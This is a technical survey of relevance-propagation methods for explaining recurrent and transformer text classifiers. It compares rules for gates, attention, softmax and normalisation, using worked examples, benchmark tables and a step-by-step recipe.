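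The equal split comes from *RUDDER* (2018), a method for spreading a delayed reward over the actions that led to it. The split conserves total relevance, but that is a weak guarantee. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* analyses a version for layers that multiply a vector by a factor computed from its length. If the factor is always 1, the layer changes nothing, so relevance should pass through unchanged. But for the vector (1, 1), the formula turns relevances of 3 and −1 into 2 and 0.

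### Is the gate already counted?

The 2017 paper defends the all-to-signal rule by arguing that the gate already had its effect in the forward pass, where it helped set the size of the product. The relevance that reaches the product depends on that size. This is correct as far as it goes. If the gate had been 0.25, the product would have been 1 and the signal would have received a relevance of 1.

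But the words also determine how far the gate opens. Suppose an earlier word had raised the gate from 0.1 to 0.5. Without that word, the score would be 0.4 instead of 2. The rule still gives the word no relevance for opening the gate, because it uses the gate's value without tracing that value back to the words.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) encountered this case in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. In their game, an agent collects coins that give a reward only after it has picked up a moneybag. They trained a simplified LSTM, without forget or output gates, to predict the final reward from the record of play. The network learned to count coins in memory and to use the moneybag to open the counter's input gate. The all-to-signal rule gave the moneybag no relevance, while the equal and proportional splits both assigned it relevance.

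The same chapter derives the rule from deep Taylor decomposition. The derivation needs a root point where the product is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the signal must be zero at that point, which makes the gate's first-order term vanish. This is weak support for the rule, because a gate of 0.001 blocks a signal almost as well as a gate of zero would. The result depends more on the sigmoid's shape than on the gate's role in the decision. The expansion is also inexact for a tanh signal, though replacing the tanh with a ReLU makes it exact.

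### Two time steps

As an example, consider an LSTM with one memory cell and no biases that reads two words. At the first word, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.8, so the cell stores their product, 0.4. At the second word, a forget gate of 0.5 halves the stored value to 0.2, and an input gate of 0.5 with a candidate of 0.6 adds 0.3. The cell now holds 0.5, and we assume the class score is 2.5.

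1. The output layer gives 2.5 to the hidden state. The output gate gets nothing, so all 2.5 reaches the cell state.
2. The cell state is the sum of 0.2 and 0.3, so the old memory receives 1.0 and the new candidate 1.5. The forget and input gates get nothing.
3. The candidate is a tanh of a weighted sum over the second word and the earlier hidden state. If the hidden state supplied a fifth of that sum, it receives 0.3 and the second word 1.2.
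4. The first word collects 1.0 through the memory and 0.3 through the hidden state.

The words receive relevances of 1.3 and 1.2, which add up to the score. Step 3 lets "not" receive relevance for changing how the network processes the next word, even though the gates receive none.

Along the route through memory, each later forget gate multiplies a word's contribution, so the contribution shrinks with distance. After ten more words, 35% of it remains if every gate is 0.9, and 0.1% if every gate is 0.5. This fading is reasonable because the network has discarded the same fraction of what it stored.

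But the division in step 2 can fail. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of LSTMs by hand so that the correct explanation was known in advance. One network adds to a counter for every "a" and subtracts for every "b". When the two balance, the cell state returns to zero, and LRP gives zero relevance to everything read up to that point. With gates at 0.982, the counter never returned exactly to zero, and LRP gave this zero relevance in only 0.2% of 1,000 test strings. With the gates almost fully open, it did so in 99.8%. Gradient times input doesn't use this division, and it gave the expected answer.

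Hao also built two networks that detect the same letter sequences by different means and classify every string identically. For the string "acb", where the "a" and the "b" together determine the class, LRP assigned relevance only to the "b" in both networks. All five methods in the study failed on one of these networks. On a bracket-matching network, however, only LRP produced sensible heatmaps.

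### The sentiment study

Arras and colleagues tried the rule on a bidirectional LSTM that other researchers had trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The network sorts sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It classified 46.3% of the 2,210 test sentences correctly, and its accuracy was 82.9% when it only had to separate positive from negative.

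They deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words, by setting the words' embeddings to zero. In correctly classified sentences, deleting the most relevant words lowered accuracy fastest when relevance was computed with LRP. In misclassified sentences, deleting the words with the most negative relevance for the true class raised accuracy most, again with LRP. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion here, as it had on newsgroup posts.

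These results come from the version of LRP that assigns each bias a share of the relevance. A variant that redistributes this share to the inputs, so that relevance is strictly conserved, performed slightly worse.

The words LRP ranked as most relevant to "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall" and "screen", which are less clearly positive. Sensitivity analysis ranked "broken-down" first.

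The heatmaps show that the sign of the relevance of "not" depends on the word that follows. In explanations of the "very negative" class, "n't" or "not" counted against the class before "waste" or "horrible", and for it before "worth", "funny" or "good". Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) later measured this pattern on the same network in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. In 213 two-word phrases like "not good", the negation's relevance to the negative class averaged 2.5 and the positive word's averaged −1.4. In 347 phrases like "very good", "very" averaged 1.1 and the adjective 4.5. They selected these phrases by the class the network had predicted, so the averages describe negation when the network handles it correctly. But the network misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and the heatmap suggests that "fails" outweighed "never".

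In the 1,104 test sentences with at least 19 words, most relevance, measured in absolute value, fell in the second half of the sentence, except in the neutral class. There, relevance was concentrated on the last words read in each direction, so it was about equal at the two ends of the sentence. Arras and colleagues suggest that relevance usually falls late because reviewers introduce a film first and judge it at the end. Fading memory is a less likely cause, since it would shift relevance towards the end of the sentence in the forward direction and towards the beginning in the backward direction. But the two directions did not behave alike, and the 2017 paper does not explain why.

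### Arithmetic with known answers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs on arithmetic for their 2019 comparison because nobody knows the correct relevance of each word in a film review. Each input is a sequence of numbers in which two occupy a special row, and the network must add those two or subtract the second from the first. Fifty networks per task, each with a single memory cell, learned this almost perfectly. A good explanation should assign all its relevance to the two numbers and follow their values, with the sign reversed for the number that is subtracted.

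| Method | Addition: relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation with first number | Subtraction: correlation with second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to signal | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.985 | −0.993 |
| LRP, equal split | 54.1% | 42.3% | 0.077 | −0.289 |
| LRP, proportional split | 18.1% | 15.0% | 0.031 | −0.084 |
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.979 | −0.988 |
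| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | 0.990 | −0.690 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | −0.259 | −0.500 |

Contextual decomposition, a 2018 method, splits each value inside an LSTM into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part due to everything else. Both this method and occlusion work for addition, where order doesn't matter, but fail for subtraction. The researchers suspect that occlusion fails because the networks were never trained on sequences with one of the two numbers missing.

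The equal split does badly here, although it identified the moneybag, probably because this network has a forget gate and the moneybag network did not. The network multiplies its memory by this gate at each time step, and the equal split assigns half the relevance to the gate each time. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the relevance remains on the direct route to a stored number, and much of the rest goes to the inputs the network read in between.

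The tasks also suit the all-to-signal rule. The standard version of the adding problem marks the two numbers with separate inputs, which Arras and colleagues removed because the correct relevance of a marker is unknown. But markers indicate when the network should store something, so they might act through a gate. The companion chapter by Arras and colleagues reports that the rule's results get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, possibly because the gates then hold some of the numbers' values. They themselves describe passing these tests as a minimum requirement.

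Gradient times input also passes the arithmetic test, so that test cannot distinguish it from LRP, but a test on the sentiment network can. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words per sentence and scaled the results so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion measured on the predicted probability scores 100. This kind of occlusion is a demanding reference because it is nearly the same operation as the word-removal test itself.

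| Method | Most relevant words removed, correct sentences | Least relevant words removed, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, proportional split | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

The newsgroup study lacked this comparison. LRP's basic rule and gradient times input give the same result on a ReLU network, but they can differ on an LSTM, which has tanh functions and products. The gradient of a saturated tanh is almost zero, but LRP passes the full relevance through it. Samek and colleagues saw a similar difference in an LSTM that read questions about pictures. Gradient times input favoured the last words of a question, while LRP could pick out "color" at the beginning.

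The all-to-signal rule is thus the better default for a standard LSTM, though a word it leaves blank may still have affected the prediction through a gate. The same choice arises with transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that treating a transformer's attention weights as constants applies the all-to-signal rule, and that a rival method uses the equal split.

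### Additive decomposition

*On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduces REAT, which uses only the hidden states and gates that the network computes while reading, without a backward pass. REAT fits most naturally with the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to the LSTM but simpler, with no separate cell state. The GRU updates its hidden state by $h_t=u_t\odot h_{t-1}+(1-u_t)\odot g_t$, where $u_t$ is an update gate.

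A naive approach would credit each word with the change it made, $h_t-h_{t-1}$. That ignores what the network later discards. REAT counts only what lasts. Let $\alpha_t$ be the fraction of the old state that survives the update at word $t$, which in a GRU is $u_t$. The fraction of $h_t$ that reaches the end of the text is then the product of all later values, $\rho_t=\alpha_{t+1}\odot\cdots\odot\alpha_T$, with $\rho_T=1$. A word's score is what survives of the state after it, minus what survives of the state before it:

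$$S(x_t)=W_c\left(\rho_t\odot h_t-\rho_{t-1}\odot h_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $W_c$ holds the output weights for class $c$. Suppose a hidden state with one component goes from 0 to 0.8 to 1.0, the second update gate is 0.5, and the output weight is 1. The naive method gives the two words relevance scores of 0.8 and 0.2. REAT gives them 0.4 and 0.6, because the second update gate halves the first word's contribution.

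The scores add up to the class score for any values of $\alpha$, because the intermediate terms cancel. The naive method is the case where every $\alpha$ is 1. The total therefore can't be used to check $\alpha$, which matters for LSTMs because Du and colleagues have to approximate $\alpha_t$ by $f_t\odot o_t/o_{t-1}$. If the output gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the forget gate is 0.9, that ratio is 8.1, although $\alpha$ is supposed to be a surviving fraction.

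REAT also credits each word with the whole of its candidate $g_t$, including the part that came from the previous hidden state, which LRP redistributes to earlier words. So when "not" changes how a GRU processes "good", REAT attributes the change to "good". In Du and colleagues' formula, a phrase's score is exactly the sum of its words' scores. The phrase scores they present as the remedy for such cases therefore include the effect of the negation but don't reveal any interaction that the word scores missed.

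The faithfulness test used 142 review sentences, each with two halves joined by "but". It deleted the half with the higher score and measured how far the predicted probability fell.

| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Naive version | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |

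REAT ranked first on all three networks, though only narrowly on the GRU. The comparison did not include LRP, and it is a very coarse test of single-word scores because there are only two halves to choose from.

REAT can help explain why a classifier made a mistake. An LSTM classified a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and REAT found that "terribly" contributed most to this prediction. When Du and colleagues replaced "terribly" with "extremely", the network classified the sentence as positive with 81.29% confidence. With "very", its confidence rose to 99.53%. They also changed "extremely" to "terribly" in two positive reviews, and the network classified both as negative.

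## Explaining transformer text classifiers

Transformers have replaced LSTMs as the usual text classifiers. They raise the same question of how to distribute relevance through a product, because every layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the words. They also contain softmax functions and normalisation layers, which fail to conserve the total relevance in different ways. The LRP methods for transformers differ mainly in how they treat these operations.

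### Where the total goes wrong

A transformer represents each token by a vector and updates all the vectors together, layer by layer. An attention head computes three further vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update position $j$, it scores every position $i$ by how well its key matches the query at $j$. It then turns the scores into weights with a softmax and takes the weighted average of the values:

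$$z_{ji}=\frac{q_j\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{ji}=\frac{e^{z_{ji}}}{\sum_{i'}e^{z_{ji'}}},\qquad o_j=\sum_i a_{ji}v_i$$

$d$ is the number of components in a key vector. The weights are positive and add up to one. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and residual connections add the output of each block to its input. Layer normalisation keeps the vectors at a steady scale by subtracting the mean of each vector's components and dividing by their standard deviation.

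Suppose an attention head gives two tokens the scores 1.10 and 0, so that their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are the single numbers 2 and −2. The output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which we take as the class score. Gradient times input assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the values, and these already add up to 1. But it also assigns a total of 1.65 to the queries and keys, because changing them would change the weights, so the relevances add up to 2.65 instead of 1.

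Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived this excess in general. For centred inputs, the relevance entering and leaving a head under gradient times input satisfies

$$\sum R(\text{inputs})=\sum_j R(o_j)+2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(z_j,v)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_j}$$

where $f$ is the class score and the covariance between scores and values uses the attention weights as probabilities. In the example it is 0.82, half of the excess. The covariance is rarely zero in practice, because the head computes scores and values from the same tokens.

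The softmax adds another difficulty. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that it returns equal weights even when every score is zero. Part of its output therefore works like a bias and does not come from any input.

Gradient times input loses almost all the relevance at layer normalisation. Its total measures how much the output changes when the whole input grows slightly, and layer normalisation almost entirely cancels such growth. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (6, 2) both normalise to (1, −1), because doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation. Ali and colleagues give the exact fraction of relevance that survives as $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x])$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant in the layer's denominator. With a variance of 1 and the common setting $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, about one millionth survives.

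### Treating weights and scales as constants

The remedy that Ali and colleagues propose, which later papers call CP-LRP, for conservative propagation, freezes the attention weights during the backward pass. The head then becomes a linear layer, and the basic rule applies to each component of the values:

$$R(v_i)=\sum_j\frac{a_{ji}v_i}{\sum_{i'}a_{ji'}v_{i'}}R(o_j)$$

Queries and keys get nothing. This is the all-to-signal rule for LSTM gates, and Ali and colleagues cite that work as its justification. They freeze the divisor in layer normalisation as well, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean:

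$$R(x_i)=\sum_k\frac{x_i\left(\delta_{ik}-\frac1N\right)}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\left(\delta_{i'k}-\frac1N\right)}R(y_k)$$

$N$ is the number of values that the layer normalises together, and $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 when $i=k$ and 0 otherwise. One can apply both formulas without programming them, by marking the weights and divisors as constants, with a `detach()` call in the PyTorch library, and then computing gradient times input.

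On a transformer trained on film reviews, the relevances then added up to roughly the class score, with small gaps that Ali and colleagues attribute to biases. They also tested the relevance rankings by starting with a text of placeholder tokens and restoring the real ones, most relevant first. The table gives the average probability of the correct class as the tokens are restored, for single sentences (SST-2) and whole reviews (IMDB).

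| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Constant normalisation only | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from normalisation. Freezing the attention weights by itself helped slightly on SST-2 and did slight harm on IMDB.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early code for these rules covered only the attention blocks and left out the activation functions in the feed-forward networks. The usual fix is the identity rule, which passes relevance through an activation function unchanged.

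### Sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues object that freezing the weights hides why the model attended to one token and not another. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of each product $a_{ji}v_{ip}$ evenly between its factors. With $p$ indexing the components of a value, this gives

$$R(a_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{a_{ji}v_{ip}}{2\,o_{jp}+\varepsilon}R(o_{jp}),\qquad R(v_{ip})=\sum_j\frac{a_{ji}v_{ip}}{2\,o_{jp}+\varepsilon}R(o_{jp})$$

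The factor of 2 keeps the total from doubling. The weights pass their half on through the softmax to the attention scores:

$$R(z_{ji})=z_{ji}\Big(R(a_{ji})-a_{ji}\sum_{i'}R(a_{ji'})\Big)$$

AttnLRP then splits each attention score's relevance evenly between the query and the key. Its softmax rule gives the same result as gradient times input for that step alone, and the bias-like part of the softmax absorbs the relevance missing from the total. For normalisation, AttnLRP uses the same rule as CP-LRP.

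In the example, the two values now receive 0.75 and −0.25, half of what CP-LRP gives them. The attention weights receive the same amounts, and the softmax reduces their total from 0.5 to 0.41.

| Method | First value | Second value | Queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| CP-LRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

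Forcing the missing 0.09 back onto the inputs can make the relevances explode. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two rules that do this on Llama 2, a 2023 language model, the relevances reached around $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. This happens because an attention score close to zero can still receive a share, which the next rule down divides by the score.

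AttnLRP is derived using deep Taylor decomposition, with the actual input as the reference point for the softmax and zero for normalisation. Sixt and Landgraf showed that such choices leave a lot of freedom, so the case for AttnLRP has to come from experiments. In the main experiment, Achtibat and colleagues added a classification layer to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained only that layer on IMDB, reaching 93% accuracy. They then zeroed token embeddings in 4,000 reviews, once starting from the least relevant token and once from the most relevant, and measured the gap between the two score curves. They did the same for next-word prediction on Wikipedia.

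| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP's lead comes from its rules for both attention and gated feed-forward layers. The gates in Llama's feed-forward networks multiply one transformed copy of the input by another. When Achtibat and colleagues switched only the attention rules from CP-LRP to AttnLRP, the IMDB result rose from 1.72 to 2.09. The rest of the gain came from splitting the products in the gated layers. Results on questions about a passage also suggest that the attention rules are not the only source of the lead. In Mixtral 8x7B, which has gated layers and also routes tokens among expert networks, the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer for 96% of questions with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP.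 For Flan-T5-XL, which has no expert routing, the figures were 94% and 91%.

Splitting relevance evenly between the factors of a product works for transformers but failed on LSTMs, probably because the forget gate halves the relevance repeatedly. In a transformer, relevance can bypass the products through the residual connections.

### The leave-one-out objection

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) challenges AttnLRP on two grounds. First, AttnLRP's explanation of a function can depend on the order in which the function is computed. Take $y=x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so $y$ is 24. If a program multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, splitting relevance evenly at each multiplication gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both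 cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

A study by You and colleagues tested whether this matters in a network, using two attention models without a softmax for handwritten digits. The models had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied queries, keys and values in a different order. Their AttnLRP maps correlated at 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

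The defect is real, but its practical scope is limited. A standard transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents regrouping them. You et al. acknowledge this and suggest only that standard attention may have a similar problem. They did not run CP-LRP on the digit models, where its result would also depend on which factor the user treats as constant.

Their second argument concerns ordinary text classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 transformer with 12 layers, on film reviews, and compared each token's relevance with the change in the class score when they masked that token, a measure called leave-one-out. The table shows the correlation between the two, and the gap between the results of deleting the least relevant tokens first and deleting the most relevant first.

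| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On single sentences, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which assumes that attention weights change linearly with attention scores. When they switched the rule off one layer at a time, the correlation with leave-one-out rose most in the middle and later layers. On full reviews, the two methods are practically tied.

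How much this counts against AttnLRP depends on whether leave-one-out is the right standard, and the deletion results suggest it is not the only one. On IMDB, ranking words by leave-one-out produced less than half the gap that either LRP method did. Reviewers usually express their verdict several times in a long review, so removing one word changes the classifier's output little, and these small changes poorly predict the effect of removing many words.

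Attention also affects leave-one-out scores, because masking a token shifts its weight to the others. Suppose the values in the earlier example were 2 and 1 instead of 2 and −2. The output would be 1.75, of which the second token contributed 0.25. Masking that token raises the output to 2, so its leave-one-out score is −0.25. Both numbers are correct, but the second relies on the output for a different text, in which the token is masked.

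Two other studies offer indirect support for AttnLRP. One of them, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), ranked the components of language models, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, by their importance to a task. AttnLRP's ranking resembled the one obtained by replacing each component's activity with its activity on another input and measuring the effect. The weaker gradient methods ranked the feed-forward blocks inaccurately but not the attention heads, which is consistent with the Llama results. However, these rankings measure the importance of components averaged over many prompts, not the importance of the words in one text.

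Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, increased the image's share of AttnLRP relevance by adjusting the keys and values of a model that answers questions about pictures. Average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether objects were present rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The relevance must therefore have tracked something about the model's use of the image, although another measure of that use might have worked as well.

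For a BERT-style classifier, the choice between the two methods matters little, and CP-LRP is simpler. For newer models with gated feed-forward layers, the evidence favours AttnLRP. Someone who wants leave-one-out values can often compute them directly. You et al. call this computationally prohibitive, which is true for long texts and large models, but a sentence of 30 tokens needs only 30 extra forward passes.

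### Relevance for word position

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about position. BERT adds a learned position vector to each word embedding. Llama uses rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier methods lose the relevance that belongs to these encodings.

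For a learned vector $P_i$ added to a word embedding $E_i$, their remedy is the epsilon rule for a sum:

$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}R(P_i+E_i)$$

The position embedding's share of the relevance is lost only if the user explains the word embedding alone. Ali and colleagues explain the combined vector, which includes both embeddings. For rotary encoding, Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP. In every layer, they assign half of the relevance that reaches each query and key to the rotation. They then add the positive parts of each token's word relevance and position relevance.

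They tested this on three Llama models fine-tuned on IMDB, restoring tokens in order of relevance as Ali and colleagues had done. The first measure is the average score for the correct class, and the second is the squared difference from the original output, where lower is better.

| Model | Method | Correct class | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | Position only | 0.771 | 6.79 |
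| Llama 2 7B | Combined | 0.796 | 6.52 |
| TinyLlama | AttnLRP | 0.803 | 8.07 |
| TinyLlama | Position only | 0.788 | 3.92 |
| TinyLlama | Combined | 0.806 | 4.92 |

The combined method improves on AttnLRP in both models. For TinyLlama, it reduced the squared difference by 39%. The 51% reduction reported in the paper is for the position-only version. With Llama 3 8B and no fine-tuning, the gain was 0.012 on multiple-choice questions and 0.003 on next-word prediction.

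It is less clear that these gains come from position. The even split gives the rotation half the relevance whatever the angle, including for the first token, which most implementations rotate by zero degrees. The position score measures how much relevance passed through a token's queries and keys in all layers, which could be informative even in a task where word order is irrelevant. The gains also depend on how the scores are added up. When Bakish and colleagues removed the step that collects positive contributions layer by layer, the result for Llama 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP. Because the final scores keep only positive parts, they no longer add up to the class score and cannot show which words counted against the class.

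### Rules for single operations

Most LRP software attaches its rules to whole modules, such as an attention block, so each new architecture needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines a rule for each basic operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication. Its program, DynamicLRP, applies these rules to the graph of operations that PyTorch already records to compute gradients.

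This graph lacks some values that LRP needs, because it stores only those needed to compute gradients. The derivative of $a+b$ with respect to either term is 1, so PyTorch stores neither term, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, at the addition and continues down the graph until it finds stored values. It uses these to recompute $a$ and $b$, then divides the relevance held at the addition and propagates it down to the point the search has reached. The computation required stays within a constant factor of an ordinary backward pass.

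The program's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes (99.92%) in the graphs of 15 models. These included BERT's successor RoBERTa, Llama 3.2, speech models and Mamba, a state-space model. Of the 25 nodes not covered, 24 were instances of the same variant of the split operation in Mamba.

A node can be covered by a rule and still have a poor one. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values. If $a=3$ and $b=-1$, the basic rule gives them 3 and −1, which shows that $b$ lowered the result. The absolute rule gives them 1.5 and 0.5, which hides this. Residual connections are additions, so this choice comes up twice in every transformer layer.

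The paper tests its text explanations on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about passages. RoBERTa-large answers by marking where the answer starts and ends, and the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer for 97.5% of examples. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model computes each token's start score from that token's own final vector, which residual connections link directly to the same token in the input. The paper doesn't compare its method with any other on this model.

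### Attention weights as explanations

Many tools display the attention weights, which need no backward pass. The weights show how one head in one layer mixed its inputs. If a token's weight for a given position is almost zero in every head of a layer, the token passed almost nothing directly to that position in that layer.

Attention weights do not show how the mixture affected the prediction. In the example above, the second token lowered the score, although the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 suggest that both tokens helped. The weights are also the same whichever class the user asks about, and they leave out the values and the feed-forward networks. In the upper layers, the vector at each position already combines information from many tokens, so a large weight on the position of "plot" may reflect information from elsewhere in the sentence.

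Attention rollout, a method from 2020, is meant to solve this last problem by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers, with an allowance for residual connections. It performs poorly in the experiments described above. On SST-2, it scored 0.713 in Ali et al.'s test, against 0.664 for a random order and 0.908 for CP-LRP. On Llama 2 with IMDB, it scored −0.64, worse than random. You et al. also cite a finding that transformers can perform surprisingly well with fixed patterns in place of learned attention, which implies that much of what the model does must happen elsewhere.

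Weighting the attention by its gradient before multiplying makes the explanation specific to a class, and this version is competitive. In the Llama 2 tests, it scored slightly lower than CP-LRP on IMDB (1.61) and higher on Wikipedia (9.79). However, it keeps only positive contributions, so a word like "not" cannot appear as evidence against a class.

### Explaining a fine-tuned classifier

1. **Choose the score.** Start from the class score and not the probability. When the model is nearly certain, the softmax at the output is almost flat, and its rule passes on almost no relevance. With two classes, explain the difference between their scores, because only the difference affects the prediction. A word that adds 1 to both scores has no influence on the outcome, but it would look important in an explanation of either score alone. Ali and colleagues explained this difference in a sentiment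 model, DistilBERT, and found that names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed reviews towards positive and "castro" towards negative. With more classes, subtracting the score of the strongest rival answers the question of why the model chose one and not the other.

2. **Set the rules.** For CP-LRP, mark attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. For AttnLRP, leave the softmax alone, mark only the divisors as constants and halve the gradient at every product of two computed values. In both cases, replace the derivative of each activation function $g(z)$ by $g(z)/z$, which implements the identity rule. Achtibat and colleagues found the epsilon rule sufficient for the linear layers of language models and needed the gamma rule only for images. Their library, LXT, also offers a slower version that computes the formulas explicitly, which is useful for checking the fast one. *Transformer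 Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same approach, input times a modified gradient, to forecasting models.

3. **Compute token relevances.** Run one backward pass to the input embeddings, multiply by the embeddings and add up the components for each token. For BERT, use the vector that already includes the position, unless the position's share is of separate interest.

4. **Keep the special tokens.** BERT puts a marker before the text and another after it, and computes the class score from the final vector of the first. Both can collect a good deal of relevance. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, CP-LRP put much of it on Llama's start marker, while AttnLRP favoured the token that held the answer. Leave these tokens out of the coloured text if necessary, but report their relevance next to it. Spreading it over the words would credit them with something the method did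 not assign to them. If the classifier works from a prompt, the instructions need the same treatment. Padding should receive nothing.

5. **Merge word pieces by adding.** Transformers split rare words, so "unwatchable" may become "un", "watch" and "able". If these have relevances of −0.4, 1.1 and 0.3, the word has 1.0. Addition is the only common choice that preserves the total. The average, 0.33, would make rare words look weak simply because the tokeniser cuts them up, and the maximum, 1.1, would hide the negative piece. Use the character positions that the tokeniser records to decide which pieces belong together. In any comparison with leave-one-out, remove all the pieces of a word at once, since a lone "un" is not a word the reader wrote.

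6. **Check the total.** Add up the relevance of all tokens, including the special ones, and compare it with the score from step 1 on a few hundred texts. Plot one against the other instead of dividing, because ratios are meaningless when the score is close to zero.

| What the totals look like | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Slightly off | Biases and, in AttnLRP, the softmax |
| Close to zero for every text | The gradient still flows through a normalisation divisor |
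| Well above the score | Both factors of a product receive the full relevance |
| Astronomically large | A rule forces the softmax's bias-like share onto its inputs |

A correct total rules out these mistakes but not a poor division among the words.

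## Testing explanations of text classifiers

Checking how an explanation divides a score among the words requires first deciding what counts as a right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse faithfulness to what the model did with plausibility to people. An explanation can have one without the other.

### A faithful explanation can look wrong

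Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, applied LRP to a convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts. In one post about radio frequencies, LRP highlighted the sender's surname, "Kolstad", as evidence for the group sci.electronics. A person who marked the relevant words in the same post left the name out. The name occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in sci.electronics, so the network probably learned it as a sign of that group. If it did, an explanation that omitted the name would be less accurate, even though it would look more sensible. The researchers inferred this from the word counts, and changing the surname and classifying the post again would test it directly.

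Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the classifier and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the classifier makes its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against measuring faithfulness by people's opinions of an explanation or their performance with it. They also advise against using human-provided labels, because an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Since every explanation simplifies the model, critics can always find a counterexample, so Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

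### Conservation and randomised weights

The easiest test is to check that the relevances add up to the class score. It cannot rank methods, because methods designed to conserve the total pass it automatically, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. The two conflicting divisions of a product constructed by You et al. both add up correctly.

The next test replaces the model's weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it for images. The weights contain everything the model learned, so an explanation that stays the same after they are replaced is useless for finding faults in the model. The test can randomise the layers cumulatively, or randomise a single layer and keep the rest. It is good at exposing the weakness of the z-plus rule, whose maps depend little on the upper layers of a deep network.

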